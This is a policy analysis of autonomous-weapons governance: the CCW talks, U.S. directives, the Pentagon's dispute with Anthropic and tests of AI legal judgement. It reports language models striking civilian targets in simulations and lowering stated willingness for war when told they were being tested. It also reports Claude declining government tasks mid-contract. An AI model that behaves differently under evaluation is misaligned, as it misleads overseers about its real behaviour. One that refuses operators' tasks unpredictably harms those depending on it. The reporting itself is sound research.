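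Statements by blocs need the same care. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, asked the conference to pursue a binding instrument urgently, yet India, Belarus and North Korea all belong to it. Even allowing for considerable overstatement of support, a majority of the CCW's parties seem to have wanted to negotiate a treaty, though it is unclear how many would accept a strong one.

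### The November conference

When the review conference opened on 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that day. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

A clear majority supported Peru's plan early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that by Thursday evening delegates had put the plan's main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed text, and someone had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday afternoon a new text called for a "framework protocol", a term that nobody in the room seemed able to explain.

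The majority then gave up one point after another. The framework protocol became a plain protocol, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text on the screen still contained "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

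Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and much of his account depends on what delegates told him about closed meetings. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, gave AFP a matching account of the central point. He said that some countries, which he did not name, had objected to "negotiate" and that the parties settled on "elaborate". The United States had also opposed a binding mandate, so Russia's objections on the last night may have saved the Americans from having to block one themselves.

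### The mandate

Under the decision of 21 November, the experts will write an instrument that sets out how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should put it into practice. They will also consider whether the law needs further development. Their 2023 mandate was only to assemble elements for a document. The conference endorsed those elements, so the experts do not have to start again.

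The experts will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. The chair will brief the CCW's parties at their meeting on 10–12 November 2027, and the experts will deliver their report in 2028. The report must include a recommendation on the instrument's legal status, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. But the experts also decide by consensus, so a state that opposes a treaty can block the recommendation and, if that fails, the protocol itself.

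The mandate also leaves open whether the instrument will prohibit anything. Thöni told AFP that the process should work out which weapons states can forbid under the law of war and which they can regulate. This is the two-tier approach, but delegates had removed the words that would have required it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might focus on what it lacked, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

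### A treaty outside the CCW

Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. The usual precedent is the ban on landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but couldn't agree to ban anti-personnel ones. Canada then invited willing states to write a ban, and they opened the Mine Ban Treaty for signature in December 1997. More than 160 states have joined, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan or Israel.

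日本時事新聞 makes the standard argument against repeating this. If the main military powers stay out, a treaty binds countries such as Japan but leaves their neighbours' weapons unrestricted. A CCW protocol would have the same problem, because it also binds only the states that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, fewer than the CCW's 128. But a CCW text would be one that Russia and the United States had agreed not to block. That might make them more likely to join, though they would probably agree only to a text that required little of them.

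Supporters of a treaty negotiated outside the Geneva talks hope that it would restrain even states that refused to sign. The landmine ban gives that hope some support, since the United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines for decades without joining it. The restraint weakened once a large war began in Europe. The United States sent such mines to Ukraine in 2024, and the next year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban. Armies may also value autonomous drones much more than they valued anti-personnel mines, which would make the drones harder to stigmatise.

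Stop Killer Robots points to a route that starts inside the CCW. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a protocol, and if a majority of the parties (65 of 128) agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states. In August the campaign counted 66 parties that were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft, so a majority looks just possible. But Article 8 requires such a conference to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so opponents could argue that they still had a veto.

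The General Assembly can start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The 163 votes in October don't show majority support for negotiating there, since the resolution asked the CCW to act. Britain and others may well have voted for it because it kept the subject in the CCW. A treaty made outside the CCW would be most useful as a clear standard for the states that joined, their arms manufacturers and the allies who fight beside them, but it would do much less for the people of Zaporizhzhia.

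Governments also discuss military AI at the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. The summits cover all military uses of AI, including decision-support systems, and produce voluntary statements. At the first, in The Hague, more than 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call for responsible use. About 60 supported a more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them. Non-binding texts are supposed to attract states that won't accept binding ones. So far, fewer of those states have endorsed REAIM's texts as the texts have become more specific, which is a poor sign for the American plan in Geneva.

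### Checking compliance when autonomy is software

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and inspectors can watch a mine being blown up. Autonomy is much harder to inspect. The same drone may wait for a person's approval or act without it, depending on a setting. An army could show inspectors one version of its software and install another later. The Pentagon's Swarm Forge test showed that published footage may not help either.

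Armies also have good reason to keep their targeting code secret, because an enemy who read it would learn how to deceive the system. In September, Türkiye stated for the record that the experts' report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Other arms-producing states would probably insist on the same.

Some rules would be easier to check than others. If a treaty required a link to an operator, wreckage without an antenna, as in Zaporizhzhia, could reveal a violation regardless of the drone's software. Software is easier to hide, because an army that expected an investigation could encrypt the drone's computer with little effort. A ban on targeting people would be even harder to enforce from wreckage, since a body found beside a destroyed drone doesn't show whether a pilot or a program selected the target.

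The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a partial solution in 2013. Armies would record each attack, including the sensor data and the operator's commands, and compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They would keep the record secret but give the fingerprint to an international body. If someone later alleged an illegal attack, the army could hand over that one record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had edited it. The draft that the experts considered in July already called for autonomous weapons to be traceable, so the idea has some support in the talks. But a fingerprint can't show that the record was accurate when the army made it, or reveal an attack that the army never recorded.

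States appear to have largely kept to the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, even though it has no inspection system. But few armies badly wanted those lasers, while many want drones that keep working when the enemy jams them. A state that suspected its rivals of cheating would be tempted to keep the forbidden software ready to install. A ban on possessing or developing autonomous weapons would therefore rest mostly on trust, while rules about hardware, records and particular attacks would give investigators evidence to examine.

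## United States policy and the dispute over suppliers' limits

The United States opposed a binding treaty in Geneva, but it has had its own rules on autonomous weapons since 2012. The rules neither ban such weapons nor require a person to approve every attack, though people often believe otherwise. In 2026 the rules became part of a public dispute, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons and the government tried to drive the company out of military business.

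### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The current public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, whose office oversaw the policy, told reporters at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

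The directive's central rule is that designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. It adds that what counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation. A commander at the town might study an empty stretch of road, then release a drone to find and attack a launcher there. That may be all the judgement the directive requires, even though nobody approves the strike itself.

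Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy differently. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this, and much of it explains how to get approval for autonomous weapons. The official may have been describing practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says there are no known reports that the United States has deployed an offensive autonomous weapon. But if this restraint is only a practice, the Pentagon can abandon it without changing any rule.

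### Testing and senior review

Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. This is stricter than the rule in Hepworth and colleagues' evacuation story, where the vehicle went ahead when its message failed to get through. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and retest the weapon after software changes.

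The directive calls for designers to reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it specifies no error rate and leaves officials to set the thresholds. Limiting such attacks therefore depends heavily on the testers. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

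Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The reviewers check the test plans or results, the legal review, the training, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and whether operators can understand the controls. The table shows which systems need this review.

| System | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
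| A drone that can attack only the truck its operator marked | No senior review |
| A supervised gun that shoots down rockets fired at a manned base or a crewed ship | No senior review |
| A supervised weapon that protects deployed drones by attacking equipment | No senior review |
| An autonomous jammer used against equipment | No senior review |
| Armed drones that find and attack launchers by themselves | Review before development and before fielding |
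| An autonomous weapon that selects people as targets | Review before development and before fielding |
| Mines, cyber weapons, unarmed drones and software that is not part of a weapon | Outside the directive |

The ICRC would ban the weapons in the sixth row, while the Pentagon would consider them case by case. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, though a law for the 2026 fiscal year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

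The last row leaves a gap in what the directive covers. At the town, the reconnaissance drones are unarmed, and the fusion agent might count as office software if it only sends a ranked list to the supervisor. The directive would then cover the armed drones but not the agent that largely determined what they hit. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system, and Just Security asks for an update that covers AI agents working before and after the shot.

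Just Security also raises a problem with "specific target groups", which the directive, like the Geneva experts' report, limits to groups such as particular formations. Suppose a brigade sends drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. If they may, software has to determine which tanks belonged to the original group, and the weapon starts to look autonomous.

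### The missing update

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI-first" fighting force. He also ordered the Pentagon to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. This order led to the dispute with Anthropic, and President Trump later applied the same idea more widely.

Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or "prevent use of" an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls this clause largely a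 response to the Anthropic case. The memorandum also keeps commanders responsible for lawful use and forbids unlawful surveillance.

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year after that. It didn't require him to loosen the rule on human judgement. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth with concerns about a rushed revision and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Horowitz, who had since left the Pentagon, was less worried because he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons.

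As of early December 2026, no updated directive appears to be public, so the public cannot tell whether the Pentagon finished the update or what it changed. Congress may know more, because a 2023 law requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it.

### Bills in Congress

A directive is only the department's own policy, and several members of Congress want to put its main rules into law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would do so. The text largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would:

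- write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law
- require that operators can supervise the systems, and that there is a way to intervene or end an attack
- require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- set up a store of reports on failures and near misses
- forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

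The second item could matter most because Directive 3000.09 permits weapons that nobody supervises after launch, and the draft seems to rule out at least some of them. A drone with no antenna, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, would have trouble meeting the draft's requirements. The draft still doesn't define appropriate judgement, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

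Other senators, including Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly, introduced their own bills. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would also have barred AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, a provision the committee left out. The committee's text was a draft for the full Senate and had no legal force at that stage.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The same Senate draft called for a military command devoted to robotics and autonomous systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced one, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the armed forces' 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Its job would be to unite the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer and to field cheap uncrewed systems quickly.

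The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authority from Congress. The memo's two signatories wrote that if Congress doesn't pass legislation, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

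Under the 2023 directive, the new commander, like the others, would need senior approval to use an autonomous weapon outside the exemptions. But an officer whose job is to field drones quickly will probably press for quick approvals, so it would help to know the terms of the updated directive before the command opens.

### Anthropic's two limits

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The military soon used Anthropic's model, Claude, extensively, including for intelligence analysis and operational planning. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Anthropic reportedly asked about the Pentagon's use of Claude, and officials began to fear that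 the company might object to some operations and restrict them.

The Pentagon then asked Anthropic and other suppliers to allow use of their AI for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but kept its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might become critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons".

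Amodei's position is much narrower than that of Heyns or Stop Killer Robots. He didn't argue that a machine must never choose whom to kill, and better models could remove his objection. His limit also didn't cover decision-support systems. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran. The reliability argument doesn't explain the surveillance limit very well, because software that spied on millions of people without mistakes would be no less alarming.

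In February the Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell responded to Anthropic's fears by saying that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a local radio station. The second denial is narrower than it seems, because the Congressional Research Service reads the directive as counting a commander's decision to launch a weapon as human involvement, even if the weapon then picks its own target.

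The Pentagon mainly objected to a company having a say over military operations. It argued that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, that elected leaders answer for how they apply it, and that a unit that plans an operation around software can't stop to negotiate with the supplier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude had already declined tasks from government users more than once, and that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract barred its use in an operation then under way overseas. Government lawyers added that a model is too large and opaque for the Pentagon to inspect the way it inspects hardware.

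These are serious worries about depending on a supplier. They would justify buying from someone else or insisting on a version of the model that the supplier can't change, but the government went further than that.

### The designation and the two court cases

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) lists the main dates from the appeals court's opinion. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the new terms. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. Defence officials then had up to 180 days to remove it from their systems.

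The ban applied to defence contractors as well as the Pentagon. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the government barred these contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

Anthropic could win in August and lose in September because Hegseth relied on two different laws, which the company had to challenge in two different courts.

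| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | A designation under a defence procurement law, and Trump's order to agencies | A designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| First ruling | 26 March: the judge temporarily blocked the government's measures | 8 April: the judges declined to suspend the designation |
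| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on all claims but one | 25 September: for the government, 2–1 |
| Status | In effect as of late September, with a government appeal expected | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic had been punished for criticising the government. She wrote that officials wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports one of her stronger points, that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger.

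The D.C. Circuit started from the wording of the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system to disrupt it. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority held that the law requires no bad motive, so Anthropic's conduct matters regardless of its reasons. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's political views. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

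Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of a law about sabotage. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the majority's reading could turn any open licensing term into a security risk. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so its objection is expected, but the concern doesn't depend on who raises it. In the majority's favour, judges have usually been reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security, especially during a war.

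At the hearing in May, two judges stressed how unpredictable AI is. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That unpredictability may be a reason for the Pentagon to avoid Claude, and it is also roughly Amodei's reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

As of 20 November 2026, the full D.C. Circuit had not announced whether it would rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks it probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

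### What other companies accepted

Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic. OpenAI said at the time that the contract allowed all lawful uses, but that its models could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. xAI had reportedly agreed to all lawful uses a few days earlier.

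OpenAI's clause depends on government policy for what it rules out, whereas Anthropic's similar-sounding limit would apply whatever that policy was. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may exclude very little, and a looser directive could make it exclude even less. Defenders of the clause can argue that the government should write the rules and the company should hold it to them.

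### Whether a supplier may set limits

The harder question in the dispute is whether a company that sells to the armed forces may keep some say over how they fight. A company can normally refuse to sell a product for a particular use, and a government can normally buy from another supplier. The dispute would have raised few questions of principle if both sides had gone no further than that.

The D.C. Circuit's majority thought this decision belonged to the president and the defence secretary, who "must determine how best to balance the competing risks". Voters can't remove Amodei as they can a president. Other suppliers could also set limits that Anthropic's supporters would like less. A supplier with large interests in China could forbid the use of its software to defend Taiwan, and few of those supporters would want to call that a matter of conscience.

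On the other side, "lawful" is a weak standard here because most of the American rules on autonomous weapons are in a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite or waive. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that Congress had passed no law on how the department uses AI models or how reliable they must be. So Anthropic wasn't defying Congress, which had not decided to let machines choose targets. The maker also knows things about its product that the buyer may not. It can set limits on that basis without taking over military decisions, as an aircraft manufacturer does when it sets a maximum speed.

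The comparison with aircraft also shows a weakness in the supplier's claim. A pilot in danger can exceed the maximum speed and accept the risk, but an officer can't overrule software that refuses a task. Commanders can plan around a limit that both sides agree on before the sale, but soldiers are put at risk if the supplier can invent or reinterpret limits during an operation. NSPM-11 is right to rule that out for systems soldiers depend on. A supplier should therefore be free to put limits in a contract and explain them publicly, and the government should be free to turn the contract down. It is much harder to justify barring contractors from unrelated business with the company because it said no.

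Even a justified limit does little to protect the people in the town, because it covers only one company's software and a competitor can supply a replacement. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a real difference by putting the human role in decisions about force into law. The Senate committee's requirement for a way to intervene would be a start, and it would apply to every system the Pentagon bought.

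## Can the machines tell lawful targets from unlawful ones?

Amodei kept Claude out of fully autonomous weapons because he thought current AI too unreliable for them. Whether he was right depends on what the machine has to do. At the town, software might only need to recognise a rocket launcher in the traffic. It might also need to judge a person's status, such as whether the man climbing out of the cab is a fighter, a hired driver or somebody trying to surrender. Hardest of all, it might need to weigh the civilian harm an attack would cause against the military gain. Some public evidence shows that software can recognise vehicles, but almost none shows that it can judge people's status. The evidence on weighing harm comes mainly from language models in simulated battles.

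### Recognising a vehicle

Most field results come from Ukraine, from people who make or buy the software. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence said in *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* (2025) that its Avengers software could identify 70 per cent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams, and took 2.2 seconds to detect one. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, adds that Avengers can find camouflaged vehicles in fog, snow or poor light. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* was still citing the 2025 figure in October 2026, so there may be no newer public figure.

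At 70 per cent, the software misses about three enemy vehicles in ten, which is a problem for the army. People in the town have more to fear from false alarms, such as the software labelling a farm truck a launcher. The 70 per cent figure doesn't measure these, since software that flagged every vehicle would find all the enemy ones. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* gives a false alarm rate of 1.6 per cent, which it attributes to CSIS, for Zvook, a Ukrainian system that identifies drones by their sound. A false alarm rate for trucks would be more useful than the 70 per cent figure.

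A more famous figure comes from a CSIS study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, which found that autonomous navigation raised drones' success rate from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. This figure has even less to do with telling targets apart, because it measures whether a drone reaches its target despite jamming and unskilled pilots. It would be just as high if the pilots had picked the wrong targets. The study also reports that recognition software once worked at 300 metres and now works at about 1 kilometre in combat, or 2 in ideal conditions. That is real progress, but a longer range doesn't mean that the software identifies targets more accurately.

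Observers without a product to sell have been more skeptical. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets independently. The Molniya strike suggests that assessment is now partly out of date. A Ukrainian drone pilot whose unit had tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech".

The dead in Zaporizhzhia included a 19-year-old student, according to Walla's *שליחות AI קטלנית* (2026). Better recognition of gas tanks would not have saved her, because software built to detect only tanks cannot detect the people standing beside them.

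### Judging a person's status

Unlike a launcher, a person can gain or lose legal protection in seconds. The law of war protects a soldier once he clearly shows that he wants to surrender, or once wounds put him out of action, provided he stops fighting. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection while he does so and regains it afterwards. His clothes, face and rifle may look the same throughout. His actions and intentions change, and an overhead camera can at best pick up hints of them.

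The one reported case of autonomous drones killing soldiers provides no evidence that such drones can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a *New Scientist* report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a test from two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died. Those instructions didn't require the drones to tell a fighter from a medic or a prisoner. The test was a one-off, and Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. As of August, the same journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the story as unconfirmed.

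DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes remotely controlled machine guns that use AI to detect and track people. The company told the BBC, for *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, that the guns have no automatic firing option because of concerns about friendly fire, and that it needs more experience to know when such an option would be safe. This caution is better evidence than a manufacturer's boasts would be. Sparing friendly soldiers should be easier than sparing civilians or surrendering enemies, because an army knows roughly where its own soldiers are and can give them beacons.

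Soldiers already surrender to machines. The Decoder reports a 2026 case, announced by President Zelensky, in which Russians surrendered to uncrewed vehicles. CSIS quotes a captured Russian soldier who had seen only drones until he surrendered. So far people have been operating the machines, and an operator watching a screen could recognise raised hands. Without an operator, the software would need to recognise the gesture, even from a man who is injured, half hidden or holding up a shirt instead of his hands. It would also have to deal with enemies who had learned to fake the gesture. No army or company seems to have published a test of this.

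### Drinkall's 90 simulations

For years researchers had little to test on proportionality. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies from 2013 to 2023 and concluded that no practical method existed for imitating the judgements that proportionality requires. Language models changed this to some extent, because they can read a description of a battle and recommend what to do, and researchers can test whether those recommendations are lawful.

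*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three language models in a simulated air war: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, a single model played six unnamed countries. Every turn, each country chose three actions from a list of 30 and explained its reasoning. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets and five on "dual-use" targets, such as bridges and power plants, that serve both soldiers and civilians. A program then summarised events for the next turn, and the simulation ended after 14 turns. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

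Drinkall used four main measures. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per run, and the dual-use target rate is the same for dual-use targets. The other two measure "tolerated harm". He gave every civilian and dual-use target a death toll, averaged from three real attacks on similar places in the past decade. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210. Mean harm is the average toll of the civilian and dual-use strikes a model chose. Maximum harm is the average toll of the worst such strike in each run. He also counted breaches, meaning runs with at least one strike on a civilian target.

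| Model | Runs with a breach | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Mean harm, turns 1–4 | Mean harm, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| All three | – | – | – | 16.5 | 27.7 |

All three models chose civilian targets. The breach rates look worse than the strike counts because six countries choosing three actions over 14 turns make 252 choices, and one bad choice is enough to count as a breach. LLaMA's 3.47 civilian strikes are about 1.4 per cent of its choices, and Gemini's 0.9 are under half a per cent. The models did not have to identify hospitals from blurry pictures. The list named the targets plainly, so these strikes were not errors of recognition.

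The rise in tolerated harm may matter more for orchestrators, which would work through a long series of decisions. Early in a run, the toll of a typical civilian or dual-use strike was between those of a power plant and a port. By the last turns, it was close to that of a railway station. An army that tested a model with single questions would miss this drift. The number of civilian strikes differed significantly between models but not between regions, although with 30 runs per model, only the gap between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically clear.

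The experiment has large limits, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. It used ordinary commercial models without military training, and their makers have since replaced them. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. The death tolls are rough estimates that ignore the time of day and any warning. Some countries had the role of a "revisionist" state, so a model may have bombed a city partly because its assigned role was aggressive. The experiment also had no human players. Officers given the same list might have hit fewer civilian targets, or about as many, so it is hard to say how alarming 0.9 strikes per run is.

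### Tests of 2026 models

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later test, is closer to a commander's job. Nine models each recommended a course of action in 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three experts in military law wrote checklists for judging the answers. The main score is how often a model's recommendation respected a legal constraint when one applied.

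Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92 per cent, GPT-5.4 Pro 88.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 85. Three large open models scored between 76 and 82. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of all violations, more than strikes on protected sites (27 per cent) or indiscriminate attacks on civilians (19 per cent). This fits the idea that weighing harm is the hardest of the tasks, at least when each target has already been identified. The strongest models mostly made subtle mistakes about proportionality, while the weakest approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

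The small models that can run on a laptop scored lowest, between 31 and 38.5 per cent. When Li and colleagues compressed them further to save memory, the scores fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent. A drone that has lost its link can use only the computer it carries, so the machines most likely to act alone would have the worst legal judgement. These models also took an average of 17 seconds or more to reach a decision, when the limit was five. Small models will improve, but drone designers will still have to accept worse judgement to save weight and power.

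The scores are somewhat suspect. Three language models graded the answers by applying the experts' checklists and voting, and all three were also being tested. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, finished first and second. The tested models also read tidy written accounts, whereas the fusion agent at the town would get conflicting camera reports. A model's refusal to answer is also weak evidence of how well it understands the law. The three leading companies' models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict and none set in the former Soviet Union, though the violence was similar.

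*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that test scores describe behaviour in use. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model saw every combination of high and low chances of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. In half the trials, the prompt began with the additional sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

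That sentence cut average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. It also changed which factor had the largest effect on the answers, from the chance of success in 17 of the 20 models to civilian deaths in 12. This happened mostly because success and public support came to matter less, and Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight on civilian lives.

Deciding to start a war is different from choosing a target, and few real tests make it so obvious to a model that it is being tested. Still, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the most, falling from 26.8 to 0.06. An army that knew only about Gemini's 85 per cent in *WARBENCH* would have little idea which of these two behaviours to expect.

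### Three thousand clean trials

Even a perfect test result proves less than it seems to. Suppose an army wants to show that its software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a launcher less than once in 1,000 times. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual standard is 95 per cent confidence, which means ruling out any failure rate that would have produced a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which

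(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To get p down to 1 in 1,000, the army needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. If there is one failure, it needs about 4,700.

Existing tests are much smaller. A model that handled all 136 *WARBENCH* scenarios perfectly could still have a real failure rate as high as 1 in 45, if each scenario counts as one trial. Ukraine's Iron Range, where manufacturers try out new equipment, ran more than 550 tests in its first year, according to UNITED24 Media. Those tests covered many products, but if they had all been trials of one system without a failure, they would have shown a failure rate below about 1 in 180.

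The trials must also resemble the situations the weapon will meet, in the proportions it will meet them. Flying past the same three farm trucks a thousand times each provides far less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. To learn whether software confuses pipes with launch tubes, testers need many different trucks carrying different loads, in rain, at dusk and half hidden by trees.

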